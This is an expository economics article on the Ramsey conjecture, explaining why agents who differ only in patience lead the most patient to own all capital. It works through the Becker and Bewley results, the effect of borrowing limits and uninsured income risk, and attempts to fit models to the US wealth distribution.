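# Economic conditions that keep the most patient agents from owning all wealth

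## The argument that the most patient end up owning everything

In the theory of economic growth, patience is how much weight an agent, such as a person or family, gives to future consumption relative to present consumption. In the standard growth model, if agents differ only in patience, the most patient one in the long run owns all the capital, meaning the machines, buildings and other assets that yield an income. Economists call this the Ramsey conjecture, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who sketched a version of it in 1928. In real economies, many people who are not especially patient hold some wealth, so economists have examined which of the model's assumptions produce the Ramsey result.

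### The saving rule

Growth models usually represent patience with one number, the discount factor β, which is below 1. An agent multiplies the utility (roughly, the satisfaction) of consumption one year from now by β, the utility of consumption in two years by β², and so on. The discount rate, ρ = 1/β − 1, is another way to express patience, and it is lower for more patient agents. A β of 0.96 means a discount rate of about 4.2%, and a β of 0.95 means about 5.3%.

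*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) distinguishes the discount rate from the interest rate. Anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r, however patient they are, must be equally pleased with £1 today and £(1 + r) in a year, because they can swap one for the other. The discount rate ρ measures how strongly a person discounts future *utility*, and it can differ between agents. The argument rests on comparing each agent's ρ with the r that everyone in the market faces.

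Write u′(c) for marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, which falls as consumption rises. Saving one more unit this year costs the agent u′ at this year's consumption. It brings in 1 + r units next year, and the agent discounts their utility by β. If the agent has already chosen the best plan, a small shift in either direction gains nothing, so the cost and the benefit are equal:

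$$u'(c_t) = \beta(1+r)\,u'(c_{t+1})$$

If r is above ρ, or equivalently β(1 + r) is above 1, marginal utility must be lower next year than this year, so consumption must be higher. The agent saves because rising consumption needs growing wealth to pay for it. If r is below ρ, consumption falls from year to year and the agent runs its wealth down. If the two are equal, consumption stays flat and so, with steady wages, does wealth. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) state in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* that an agent accumulates wealth if and only if β times the gross return on capital, after depreciation, exceeds 1.

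Logarithmic utility, u(c) = ln c, makes the rule easy to compute, because consumption is then multiplied by β(1 + r) each year. At an interest rate of 5%, an agent with a β of 0.96 increases its consumption by 0.8% a year, while an agent with a β of 0.95 reduces its consumption by 0.25% a year. These rates don't depend on either agent's initial wealth.

### Why only one discount rate can match the interest rate

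Under this rule, if the interest rate were constant, agents with ρ above r would shrink towards nothing and agents with ρ below r would grow without limit, as Hayashi (2019) describes in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*. In the standard model, though, the interest rate equals what one more unit of capital adds to output, net of wear, which falls as capital accumulates.

Suppose three households have discount rates of 4%, 5% and 6%, in an economy where capital is scarce and yields 8%. All three save at first, and their saving pushes the yield down. Once it drops below 6%, the least patient household starts to sell assets, and the other two buy them. The yield can settle only at 4%, the discount rate of the most patient household. At 5%, the middle household would keep its wealth steady, but the most patient one would still be saving and pushing the yield lower. Below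 4%, all three would run down their capital, which would make capital scarcer and raise its return. At 4%, the two less patient households are still running down whatever they have left.

In the long run, r = ρ must hold for every agent that still has capital and whose wealth is neither growing nor shrinking. As Hayashi points out, no single r can equal several different values of ρ. A household with a discount rate of 4.1% loses out to one at 4.0% just as surely as a household at 10% does, only more slowly.

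The less patient agents' final wealth depends on how much they can borrow. Ramsey supposed that an agent whose discount rate ρ exceeded the interest rate r would use up all its capital and then borrow as much as lenders allowed. For simplicity, he set that limit at the debt whose interest left the borrower just enough to survive.

### Rae, Fisher and Ramsey

The economist John Rae described the mechanism in 1834, before it was formulated mathematically. In *Statement of Some New Principles on the Subject of Political Economy*, Rae argued that someone with a weak desire to accumulate will gradually sell any assets whose returns lie in the future, because more provident neighbours offer him more than he thinks the assets are worth. People whose desire to accumulate is below their society's average "are gradually reduced to poverty". Rae also saw that only relative patience matters. Artisans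 who never thought of saving in England began to accumulate property in North America, where returns were higher.

Irving Fisher, an American economist who built on Rae, made much the same argument a century later in *The Theory of Interest* (1930). He wrote that durable property tends to pass to people who value the future highly, and that a spendthrift usually keeps getting poorer until he has lost all his capital "except his own person". Fisher thought the loan market sped this up, so that "the improvident sink like lead to the bottom". If everyone lived as a hermit, he argued, fortunes would be harder both to build and to waste, and wealth would be more evenly spread.

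In Ramsey's version, on the last page of his paper, n families live forever, each with its own constant discount rate ρ. An income of x₁ gives a family all the utility it could conceivably enjoy, which he called bliss, and no one can live on less than x₂. Once the economy has stopped changing, every family with ρ below the interest rate r must have reached bliss, or its spending would still be rising. Every family with ρ above r must be at subsistence, or its spending would still be falling. Society therefore divides into two classes, in Ramsey's words "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". If m families are in the patient group, total output is m·x₁ + (n − m)·x₂. This equation and the rule that r equals the marginal product of capital together determine the capital stock and the interest rate.

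Ramsey's model leaves a whole class of patient families owning the wealth, rather than a single family, because they stop saving when they reach bliss, the ceiling on utility. They reach it before their saving has driven the interest rate r down to the lowest discount rate ρ among them. Ramsey set aside any family with ρ exactly equal to r as too rare to matter. In later models, which have no ceiling on utility, that family ends up owning everything.

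Ramsey's reasoning was also narrower than the conjecture now named after him. It describes what a steady state must look like but leaves open whether an economy would reach one. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, call the claim about eventual ownership a later "folk result". In 1980 Robert Becker proved a version for households that cannot borrow, and in 1982 Truman Bewley proved one for households that can. Ramsey's passage on inequality has still had little attention, as Attanasio notes in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (2015), although in 1998 Per Krusell and Anthony Smith used three types of people with different degrees of patience to try to reproduce the distribution of wealth in the United States. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, use "Ramsey conjecture equilibrium" for an outcome in which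 only the most patient own capital, and look for the conditions that lead to it rather than to outcomes in which others also own some.

### Three things that "owning everything" can mean

Becker and Bewley proved different things, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

Bewley assumed complete markets, in which agents can trade claims on every future date and event, including their own future income. An impatient worker can therefore sell the wages of later decades to consume more now, and those wages belong to someone else when they are earned. The most patient agents end up owning all the capital and consuming all the output, while everyone else's consumption falls to zero, an outcome called *consumption dominance*. *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents* (Drugeon and Wigniolle, 2018) solves a case explicitly, with logarithmic utility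 and a standard production function. There too, one agent's consumption stays positive and all the others' tends to zero.

In Becker's economy nobody can borrow, even against future wages. The most patient household still ends up owning all the capital, but the others keep consuming their wages, so there is *capital dominance* without consumption dominance. Mitra and Sorger prove a strong form of capital dominance in a continuous-time model, where only the most patient household holds any capital after some finite date.

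In the weakest outcome, the most patient agent takes over only in *relative share*, while the others also grow richer. Suppose the return on capital stays at 8% however much capital there is. With logarithmic utility, the wealth of an agent with a β of 0.96 then grows by about 3.7% a year, and that of an agent with a β of 0.95 by 2.6%. Both fortunes grow without limit, but the second agent's share of the total goes to zero. Drugeon and Wigniolle also analyse an economy of this type, and find that the less patient agents' consumption keeps growing at its own steady rate but becomes negligible relative to the most patient agent's.

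These outcomes are very different for an impatient agent, and a condition that prevents one may do nothing to prevent another. The clearest example is the ban on borrowing, which protects the consumption of impatient agents but leaves the ownership of capital as concentrated as before.

### How long it takes

With logarithmic utility and complete markets, we can calculate how fast a more patient agent's consumption grows relative to a less patient one's. An agent's wealth here means its assets plus the present value of all its future wages. The agent does best to consume a fixed fraction, 1 − β, of that wealth each year, where β is its discount factor, so its wealth grows by the factor β(1 + r). This consumption rule is the special case of Drugeon and Wigniolle's solution in which agents have no extra bias towards the present. The interest rate, r, cancels when we divide one agent's growth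 factor by another's, so the ratio of their consumption is multiplied each year by the ratio of their discount factors. With discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, that multiple is 0.96/0.95, so the consumption ratio grows by about 1.05% a year and doubles about every 66 years.

| Discount factors | Ratio of consumption doubles in | From equal consumption to 90% of the total | To 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
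| 0.94 and 0.91 | 21 years | 68 years | 142 years |
| 0.96 and 0.95 | 66 years | 210 years | 439 years |
| 0.96 and 0.959 | 665 years | 2,108 years | 4,409 years |

These times apply to dynasties and institutions more than to individuals. An agent with a β of 0.96 that starts with a hundredth of the consumption of an agent with a β of 0.95 needs about 440 years to catch up. The times are longer if people dislike uneven consumption more than logarithmic utility implies. For instance, every figure in the table doubles if marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of consumption. Ramsey thought that an economy might need centuries to reach equilibrium even if everyone had the same discount rate. So the lack of any sign of a single owner is weaker evidence against the model than it first appears, at least where differences in patience are small.

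The impatient agent consumes more at first. If two agents start with equal wealth, the one with a β of 0.95 consumes 5% of it in the first year while the more patient one consumes 4%, and the impatient agent continues to consume more for about 21 years. Hayashi observes that the outcome is efficient, and that with equal earnings and equal starting capital neither agent would swap its whole path of consumption for the other's. This defence is much weaker when the "agents" are families, because nobody chooses the family, generation or temperament they are born with.

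Many experiments find that people have a present bias, an extra discount on everything that is not happening now, which the model above leaves out. Drugeon and Wigniolle model this bias by multiplying all future utility by a further factor b, where b = 1 means no bias. With logarithmic utility, the agent then consumes the fraction (1 − β)/(1 − β + bβ) of its wealth each year. The agent that consumes the smallest fraction still ends up owning everything, but it may not be the one with the highest β. Someone with a β of 0.97 and a b of 0.7 consumes 4.2%, and loses in the long run to someone with a β of 0.96 and no bias, who consumes 4.0%.

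### The premises

Written out in full, the argument for the strongest outcome, consumption dominance, has eight premises besides the difference in patience itself:

1. Agents can borrow freely against their future income.
2. Incomes are certain, or agents can insure them in full, so that nobody saves out of fear of a bad year.
3. Each agent's discount rate is fixed, however rich or poor the agent becomes, and nobody values wealth except for the consumption it will pay for.
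4. Agents last forever. If the agents are families, each generation must care about the next as it cares about its own future.
5. Fortunes stay whole, and do not break up among several heirs.
6. Agents are price-takers: each treats the interest rate as something its own saving does not affect, even an agent that has come to own most of the capital.
7. All agents have equally accurate beliefs about the future.
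8. All agents earn the same return on their wealth.

Each of the next eight sections drops one of these premises, in the order listed. Later sections turn to an economy in which automation has removed wages, and to AI agents that save and invest.

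## Borrowing limits and what the impatient keep

The argument for consumption dominance assumes that agents can borrow freely against their future income. The share of that income they can pledge determines how much the impatient have left to live on in the long run.

### Bewley's economy and Becker's

Truman Bewley's theorem in *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory* (1982) assumes a finite number of consumers who live forever and trade in complete markets. The impatient consumers sell their future wages to consume more in the early years. In the long run, the interest rate equals the discount rate of the most patient consumer, so everyone else's consumption keeps falling.

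How far impatient households' consumption falls depends on the utility function. If marginal utility is finite at zero consumption, their consumption reaches zero and stays there. In Mitra and Sorger's description of Bewley's result, only the most patient household consumes anything after some finite date. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility grows without bound as consumption shrinks, so consumption approaches zero without reaching it. For example, a household with a β of 0.91, facing an interest rate set by one with a β of 0.94, consumes 3.2% less each year.

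Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, added one restriction: no household's capital can go below zero. The saving rule from the previous section then becomes an inequality:

$$u'(c_t) \ge \beta(1+r)\,u'(c_{t+1})$$

The two sides are equal if the household owns capital. A household with none may want to move some of next year's consumption to this year, which would make the two sides equal, but nobody will lend to it.

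In a steady state, consumption is the same every year, so the inequality implies that r can't be above any household's discount rate ρ. If a household owns capital, r must equal its ρ. So only the most patient household can own capital, and every other household spends exactly its wage. If several households tie as the most patient, they own all the capital between them, and the steady-state conditions don't determine how they split it.

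### A worked example with two households

Suppose the patient household has a β of 0.94 and the impatient one a β of 0.91. Each supplies one unit of labour and takes prices as given. Output is K^0.36 × L^0.64, where K is capital and L is labour, so owners of capital receive 36% of output and workers 64%. Each year 5% of the capital wears out. Without borrowing, the steady state can be derived in six steps.

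1. The interest rate equals the patient household's discount rate, 1/0.94 − 1, or 6.38%.
2. Capital must also earn enough to cover wear, so its marginal product is 6.38% + 5% = 11.38%.
3. With k as capital per unit of labour, the marginal product is 0.36 × k^(−0.64). Setting this equal to 0.1138 gives k = 6.04. There are two units of labour, so total capital is 12.09.
4. Output is 2 × 6.04^0.36 = 3.82. Workers receive 64% of it, which is 1.22 for each household.
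5. Capital earns the other 1.38. Replacing worn-out capital takes 0.60 of this, leaving 0.77.
6. The patient household consumes its wage and all the net income from capital, 1.99 in total. The impatient household consumes 1.22.

The impatient household has a discount rate of 9.9%, so it has no wish to save at 6.38%. One household therefore owns 100% of the capital and does 62% of the consuming. (A patient household that took its own effect on the interest rate into account would hold less capital, to keep the return up.)

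Adding more impatient households widens the gap between ownership and consumption. With one patient household and 99 impatient ones, capital per worker and the wage stay the same. The owner now consumes about 39.8, more than 32 times as much as any other household, but the 99 households that own nothing still account for three quarters of consumption.

The impatient household's wage also depends on capital that the patient household accumulated. If both households in the example had a β of 0.91, they would stop saving when total capital reached 7.9, and the wage would be 1.05 instead of 1.22. But each would own half of that smaller capital stock and consume 1.44. So the impatient household earns a 16% higher wage alongside a patient household than alongside another impatient one, but consumes 15% less in the steady state.

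With unlimited borrowing, the steady state has the same interest rate, capital and output, but the patient household consumes all of the 3.22 left after replacing worn-out capital. The impatient household's wages all go to servicing its debt to the patient one. At an interest rate of 6.38%, a claim to those wages, 1.22 a year forever, is worth 19.2, well above the 12.09 that all the physical capital is worth. The ban on borrowing prevents the impatient household from pledging its future wages, which are its most valuable asset.

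Capital dominance can also arrive much sooner than consumption dominance. Suppose the impatient household starts with half the capital, has logarithmic utility, and faces the steady-state wage and interest rate throughout. Its best plan is to consume about 2.2 in the first year and 3.2% less each year after that, until its capital runs out after about 19 years and its consumption has fallen to its wage. In the full economy the wage and interest rate would change over this period, so 19 years is only a rough estimate.

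### Whether the economy reaches the steady state

Like Ramsey's argument, Becker's theorem covers only the steady state. Whether an economy that starts elsewhere would reach that state depends on how the model treats time.

In *A characterization of Ramsey equilibrium* (1987), Becker and the mathematician Ciprian Foias studied how Becker's discrete-time model behaves outside the steady state. Under standard assumptions, they could show only that each impatient household's capital returns to zero infinitely often, and the household may own some capital between those dates.

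They also found that the economy can cycle forever. This can happen if the return per unit of capital falls so steeply that a larger stock earns less in total. When capital is scarce, its owner has a high income and saves a lot. Capital is then abundant in the next period, so the owner's income falls sharply and the owner saves little, which makes capital scarce again.

*Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* (Becker, Borissov and Dubey, 2015) gives a numerical example of such a cycle. Its two households can borrow a little, but the mechanism is much the same. Capital wears out completely each period, and the stock alternates between 0.94 and 1.13. When the stock rises by 20%, total income from capital falls by more than nine tenths, from 7.5 to 0.56, while labour income rises from 2 to 9.5.

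Those figures prove that a cycle is possible, but only if the households have very unusual preferences. The patient household consumes 8.13 in one period and 7.94 in the next. For this plan to be optimal, its marginal utility must be four times as high at 7.94 as at 8.13, though consumption is only 2.3% lower. If the impatient household has logarithmic utility, its β must be below 0.03, or it would start saving in the periods when wages are high. Even in this cycle, the patient household owns all the capital in every period.

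Two other examples are more damaging to the conjecture because ownership never settles in them. In *Equilibrium Dynamics with Many Agents*, Becker (2006) reports one by Michael Stern in which every impatient household keeps returning to a substantial holding of capital. Its capital still hits zero again and again, as the 1987 theorem requires, but the peaks in between don't shrink toward zero. The saving rule shows how an impatient household could come to hold capital: it will save for a period if its wage is about to drop and the return on capital is about to be high. In the other example, by Becker, Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra, the *most patient* household repeatedly runs out of capital, and the less patient households own all of it at those dates.

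None of this can happen in the two-household example. Becker and Foias proved that the economy converges to the steady state if total income from capital always rises with the amount of capital. With the production function used here, capital always earns 36% of output, so the condition holds.

Mitra and Sorger removed the need for any such condition by working in continuous time, as Ramsey had. They proved that from any starting point, all capital holdings, prices and consumption levels converge to the steady state. The key step in their proof is to show that capital can't rise to a peak above its steady-state level and then fall.

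Suppose capital peaked above its steady-state level. The interest rate there is below every household's discount rate, so every household that owns capital is reducing its consumption. Households without capital consume their wages, which peak when capital does and so aren't rising. Total consumption is therefore falling just after the peak, while output net of depreciation is momentarily flat because capital is. The difference between the two is net investment, which was zero at the peak and is now positive. This means capital is still growing, which contradicts the assumption that it had peaked.

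This rules out cycles around the steady state. Capital can rise from below the steady-state level to above it, but it can't fall back below, because it would have to peak first. From some date on, it stays on one side, and Mitra and Sorger show that it converges. The wage then changes too slowly to give an impatient household a reason to save. A household that still owns capital runs it down to zero in finite time, as in the 19-year calculation above, and never has a reason to save again.

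The proof breaks down in discrete time because capital can jump from well below the steady-state level to well above it in a single period, before any household can revise its saving. The timing of wages also matters. In a discrete-time version by Kirill Borissov, workers are paid before production instead of after it, and the economy always converges.

Mitra and Sorger don't claim that either way of modelling time is better, and they warn against intuitive explanations that ignore the choice. Still, in the discrete-time examples, impatient households at best hold capital for a while, lose all of it, and start again from nothing. The cycle with known figures also depends on returns that change by a factor of 16 from one period to the next.

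### Borrowing against a few years of wages

Most real borrowers are somewhere between Becker's households, who cannot borrow against future wages, and Bewley's, who can borrow against all of them. Becker and colleagues model the cases in between by letting each household owe up to the present value of its next N wages. If N is zero, the model is Becker's economy, and as N grows without limit, the steady state approaches Bewley's outcome.

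For every N, there is a single steady state, in which all the impatient households owe as much as they can. The most patient household owns all the capital and is also owed all the debt. If β is the *patient* household's discount factor and w is the wage, an impatient household consumes

$$c = w\,\beta^{N}$$

To see why, take N = 10 in the two-household example. The present value of ten wages of 1.22, at 6.38%, is 8.84. The impatient household's debt stays at this amount because each year one wage leaves the ten-year window it can borrow against and another enters. Interest on the debt is 0.56, which leaves 0.66 of the wage to live on. The household is in effect living on the present value of the wage it will earn ten years from now, which is 1.22 × 0.94^10 = 0.66.

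The table applies the formula to other values of N in the same example.

| Years of wages a household can borrow against | Impatient household's debt | Its consumption | Patient household's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Becker) | 0 | 1.22 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| 5 | 5.10 | 0.90 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 8.84 | 0.66 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 13.60 | 0.35 | 2.86 |
| 40 | 17.55 | 0.10 | 3.11 |
| All (Bewley) | 19.16 | 0 | 3.22 |

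Every additional 11 years or so of borrowing capacity halves what the impatient household has left to live on. The household's discount factor doesn't appear in the formula, so a household with a β of 0.93 ends up as poor as one with a β of 0.5. Ramsey's borrowing limit is the debt whose interest leaves the household just enough to survive on. If survival took 0.35 a year, that limit would put the household in the 20-year row.

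Capital is 12.09 and output is 3.82 in every row. In this model, easier credit does not raise long-run output and only moves consumption from the impatient to the patient. Becker and colleagues find that consumption inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, rises steadily with N, and they take this as support for Fisher's view that the loan market transfers wealth from the impatient to the patient.

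Loosening the borrowing limit has a less regular effect on stability. If households can't borrow at all, the discrete-time economy may cycle. If they can borrow against exactly one period of wages, it always converges, as Borissov and Dubey showed in earlier work. If they can borrow against two periods, cycles are possible again, as in the example with the strange households. Becker and colleagues leave open what further conditions would guarantee convergence.

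### Whom the limit protects

The table compares only steady states, so it doesn't establish that a borrowing limit is good for impatient households. It leaves out what they did with the money they borrowed before reaching the steady state.

An impatient household in Becker's steady state lives on its wage of 1.22. If a lender offers it unlimited credit at 6.38%, its best plan is to consume 1.83 in the first year, 50% more than its wage, and then 3.2% less each year. This assumes that the household has logarithmic utility and is too small to affect the interest rate. Its consumption falls below its wage after about 13 years. Consumption is 0.36 after 50 years and 0.07 after a century, when nearly all of the wage goes to the lender.

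At the household's own discount rate on the day it signs, the loan is worth as much as an 8% rise in consumption every year forever. A borrowing limit that prevents the loan therefore harms the household as it is on that day, but protects whoever has to live on what is left in later decades. If the household is a single long-lived agent, the limit protects that same agent later in life. If it is a family, as models with infinite lives usually suppose, the limit protects descendants who had no say in the loan and would otherwise inherit a debt that takes 70% of their wage after 50 years and 94% after 100.

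The limit also hurts patient households by depriving them of borrowers. In the two-household example, the patient household's long-run consumption is 1.99 under the ban and 3.22 without it, although to reach the higher figure it must first consume less and lend the difference. At the time of the loan, both households would therefore prefer to have no limit.

The borrowing limit protects only a household's wage. In this example, a household that can't borrow is sure of 1.22 a year because its labour earns that much. If labour earned nothing, the same limit would leave the household with nothing.

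## Income risk that cannot be insured

So far we have assumed that every household knows all its future wages. But workers fall ill and lose jobs, and they can only partly insure against the lost income. This risk gives an impatient household a reason to own some capital, even at an interest rate that would otherwise lead it to sell all of it.

### Saving against a bad year

Bewley, Mark Huggett and Rao Aiyagari developed the standard model of this problem in work published between 1977 and 1994. The model has many households that live forever, each earning a wage that varies at random. Nobody sells insurance against a low wage. Households can protect themselves only by holding one safe asset, which pays the interest rate r, and they can borrow only up to a limit. In Huggett's version the asset is a bond or a loan, and in Aiyagari's it is productive capital. Because there are so many households,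 good and bad luck average out, so the interest rate and the average wage stay constant while individual households' wages and wealth rise and fall.

The saving rule now contains an average, written E, over everything that might happen next year:

$$u'(c_t) \ge \beta(1+r)\,E\left[u'(c_{t+1})\right]$$

As before, the two sides are equal if the household carries any wealth into next year. Risk matters because a fall in consumption raises marginal utility more than an equal rise lowers it. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1 if next year's consumption is sure to be 1. If consumption is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, marginal utility is either 2 or 0.67, for an average of 1.33. An extra unit next year is then worth a third more to the household, although its average consumption is the same. Economists call the resulting saving precautionary saving.

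### Why the interest rate is below every discount rate

In Becker's steady state, the interest rate r equals the most patient household's discount rate, and that household is content to keep whatever wealth it has. Once wages are random, it wants more wealth no matter how much it has. Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, proved that if r is at least as high as an agent's discount rate ρ, and the agent's income is random enough, its consumption grows without bound with probability one, and so does its wealth.

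When r equals ρ, the saving rule implies that the value of an extra unit of wealth is never expected to rise from one year to the next. This value also can't fall below zero, so by a theorem of Joseph Doob it must converge. If it converged to a positive number, consumption would become nearly constant. But a household can match constant consumption to its means only if it knows how much its future wages are worth, and that amount keeps changing because wages are random. So the value of extra wealth must go to zero, which means consumption goes to infinity.

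A simple case makes this concrete. Suppose a household with logarithmic utility earns a wage w, and each year there is a probability p that it loses this wage forever. If it has capital k when that happens, it will consume the fraction 1 − β of its remaining wealth, which is (1 − β)(1 + r)k in the first year. While the wage lasts, the household builds up capital to some target and then consumes its wage and its interest, w + rk. At the target, the saving rule requires

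$$\frac{1}{w+rk} = \beta(1+r)\left[\frac{1-p}{w+rk} + \frac{p}{(1-\beta)(1+r)k}\right]$$

If r equals ρ, then β(1 + r) is 1, and the equation holds only if the household consumes the same amount with its wage as without it. But it would consume w + rk with the wage and rk without, so no finite k satisfies the equation. At lower interest rates the equation has a solution. The table gives the solution for both types of household in the two-household example, when the chance of losing the wage is 1% a year.

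| Interest rate | Target capital of a patient household (β = 0.94), in years of wages | Target capital of an impatient household (β = 0.91), in years of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| 6% | 37.6 | 2.6 |
| 6.3% | 174 | 2.8 |
| 6.38% | no limit | 2.9 |

The impatient household always wants savings worth two or three years of wages, but the patient household's target grows without bound as the interest rate approaches its own discount rate of 6.38%. *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time* (Höfer 2025) proves the general result that total saving goes to infinity as the interest rate r rises to the discount rate ρ.

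No economy has an infinite amount of capital, so r has to settle below the discount rate of even the most patient households. At that rate they too would run their wealth down if their wages were safe. Stachurski and Toda (2019), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, show what this does to a large fortune. If a is a household's wealth including this year's wage, and y is next year's wage, then once a is large enough,

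$$a_{t+1} \le \varphi\, a_t + y_{t+1}, \qquad \varphi < 1$$

With logarithmic utility, φ can be any number between β(1 + r) and 1. At an interest rate of 5%, a very large fortune therefore halves in about 53 years in a patient household and about 15 years in an impatient one, ignoring new wages. Rich households run their wealth down towards their targets, and poor ones save up towards theirs. This leads to a stationary wealth distribution in which everyone's wealth stays finite.

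This result requires a condition on preferences. Höfer notes that with exponential utility, under which people dislike a gamble over a fixed sum equally however rich they are, wealth can grow without bound even if r is below ρ, in which case no stationary distribution exists. Most economists consider this utility unrealistic for large fortunes, because it implies that a billionaire would fear a $1,000 bet as much as a poor person would.

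### How much the impatient end up owning

The target-wealth equation also gives a rough idea of who owns the capital. Suppose that each type makes up half of the households, that output follows the same production function as before, and that the interest rate adjusts until households want to hold as much capital as firms use. The calculation below counts only households that still earn a wage and have reached their target.

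| Yearly chance of losing the wage | Interest rate | Patient households' share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 70% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 6.4% | 99.7% |
| 0 (Becker) | 6.4% | 100% |

With a 1% risk, the patient half of the population owns 82% of the capital. As the risk shrinks, the interest rate rises toward the patient households' discount rate and the economy approaches Becker's, in which they own all the capital.

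The impatient households in this table own something in every row with risk because they might lose their whole wage, and with logarithmic utility nobody can bear to be left with nothing. If the worst that can happen is milder, they may hold no capital at all. Höfer derives an exact test for this. Suppose the wage moves between a high level and a low one, and households cannot borrow. In annual terms and with logarithmic utility, a household holds nothing if

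$$p\left(\frac{w_{high}}{w_{low}}-1\right) \le \frac{1+\rho}{1+r}-1$$

where p is now the yearly chance of dropping from the high wage to the low one. The left side measures how much the risk raises the value of saving, and the right side measures how much the household's impatience lowers it. The chance of recovering from the low wage doesn't appear, because a household decides whether to start a buffer while its wage is high.

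In the two-household example, r is below 6.38%, so the right side is at least 3.3% for an impatient household. If its wage can fall by half but no further, it holds nothing unless the chance of this is above 3.3% a year. If its wage can fall by only a quarter, the chance would have to be above 9.9%. Suppose the chance of losing half the wage is 1% a year. Patient households would also hold nothing if r were below 5.3%, but someone has to own the capital, so r must be between 5.3% and 6.38%. For any r in that range, impatient households own nothing, so patient households own all the capital even though nobody can insure their wage. The risk only affects how the patient households divide the capital among themselves.

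Uninsured risk blocks the Ramsey outcome only if it is large enough relative to the gap in patience. When the gap is small, a very small risk is enough. For example, with discount factors of 0.96 and 0.959, a yearly chance of just over 0.1% of losing half the wage can make the less patient household hold some savings as a buffer.

Risk also changes what happens when households can borrow freely. A lender who wants certain repayment can count only on the lowest wage a household might earn. If the wage averages 1.22 and can fall to 0.80, the household can pledge at most 0.80 a year. Chamberlain and Wilson show that a household with such a debt limit behaves exactly like one that cannot borrow and earns only the part of the wage above the minimum. An impatient household may pledge the safe part of its wage, but it keeps the risky part, which averages 0.42 here. Its consumption therefore doesn't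 fall toward zero as it does in Bewley's 1982 economy. As the risk shrinks, so does the part of the wage it cannot pledge, and consumption dominance returns.

### Private information

These models assume that insurance is missing. It may be missing because an insurer can't tell whether a person who asks for help really needs it. Espino (2004), in a working paper also titled *On Ramsey's Conjecture*, asks which allocations are efficient in the standard growth model when people have private information about themselves that nobody else can check. In the version published in 2005, how much people want to consume changes randomly, and only they can observe these changes. Espino found that the most patient people then don't end up with all the wealth, as Suen (2010) notes in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*.

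The outcome is similar to that of uninsured wage risk, but the cause is different. If everyone can see wages, a government or an insurance company could in principle insure them in full, and the most patient agents would then end up owning all wealth. Better insurance markets could not bring this about in Espino's economy, because no insurer there can verify a claim.

### Fitting the distribution of wealth in the United States

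Economists have used these models to ask how much of actual wealth inequality comes from differences in patience. They usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if a single household owns everything. The Gini coefficient for wealth in the United States is about 0.8. Stachurski and Toda report that it is 0.32 in Aiyagari's 1994 model, where all households are equally patient and differ only in their luck with wages.

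Households in Krusell and Smith's 1998 model have one of three discount factors, 0.9858, 0.9894 or 0.9930 per quarter, which are equivalent to discount rates of about 5.9%, 4.4% and 2.8% a year. A household's discount factor can change at random, which represents a new generation of the family with a different temperament, and the highest and lowest values last 50 years on average. The Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.82 with three discount factors, compared with 0.25 when all households share one.

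Both wage risk and changes in a family's patience limit the concentration of wealth in this model, so it is not a pure test of the Ramsey argument. A patient dynasty that has built a fortune will sooner or later produce an impatient generation that spends it. The wage risk is also mild. Productivity varies by 2%, and spells of unemployment last two quarters on average, so households need little precautionary wealth.

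Carroll, Slacalek and Tokuoka (2013), in *The Distribution of Wealth and the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, gave households a more realistic mix of temporary and permanent income shocks and kept each household's discount factor fixed for life. They also gave households a small chance of dying each quarter, to keep the distribution of income stable. When all households had the same discount factor, the richest 1% owned about 10% of all wealth, compared with roughly a third in the United States. They then spread discount factors evenly across a range, choosing the range that best matched the shares of wealth held by the richest 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of households. In the best fit, quarterly discount factors lay within 0.0060 of 0.9876. The model then also came reasonably close to the shares of the top 10% and top 1%, which they had not tried to match.

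Carroll and his co-authors call this a modest amount of variation, but it looks larger in annual terms. Discount rates run from about 2.6% to 7.7% a year, so the least patient household discounts the future about three times as fast as the most patient. They also say their estimate probably reflects other differences between people, such as age, investment opportunities, taxes and attitudes to risk. It is better read as the spread in patience needed to explain wealth inequality without those other differences than as a measurement of how much patience really varies.

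The model does match some evidence that Carroll and colleagues did not use to estimate it. If many households are impatient and hold little wealth, they should spend much of any windfall. When all households in the model share a single discount factor, they spend about 10% of a one-off payment within a year. With the estimated spread of discount factors, they spend about 20%, or about 40% if the model is fitted to easily accessible savings instead of total wealth. Carroll and colleagues read the empirical literature as putting most estimates between 20% and 60%.

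In *How Important Is Discount Rate Heterogeneity for Wealth Inequality?*, Hendricks (2005) found a much smaller role for differences in patience. The households in his model start work at 22, retire at 64 and live to 90 at most, and shocks to their earnings are almost permanent. When he introduced three discount factors that differed by 0.3%, following Krusell and Smith, the Gini coefficient of wealth rose by less than 0.01.

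That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Hendricks's spread in discount factors was only about a fifth as wide as Krusell and Smith's. Their discount factors differ by about 0.36% per quarter, or around 1.5% a year, while a period in his model is a full year. But Hendricks also tried a spread ten times as large, about twice Krusell and Smith's, and the Gini coefficient still rose by only 0.01 to 0.08, compared with 0.57 in Krusell and Smith's model.

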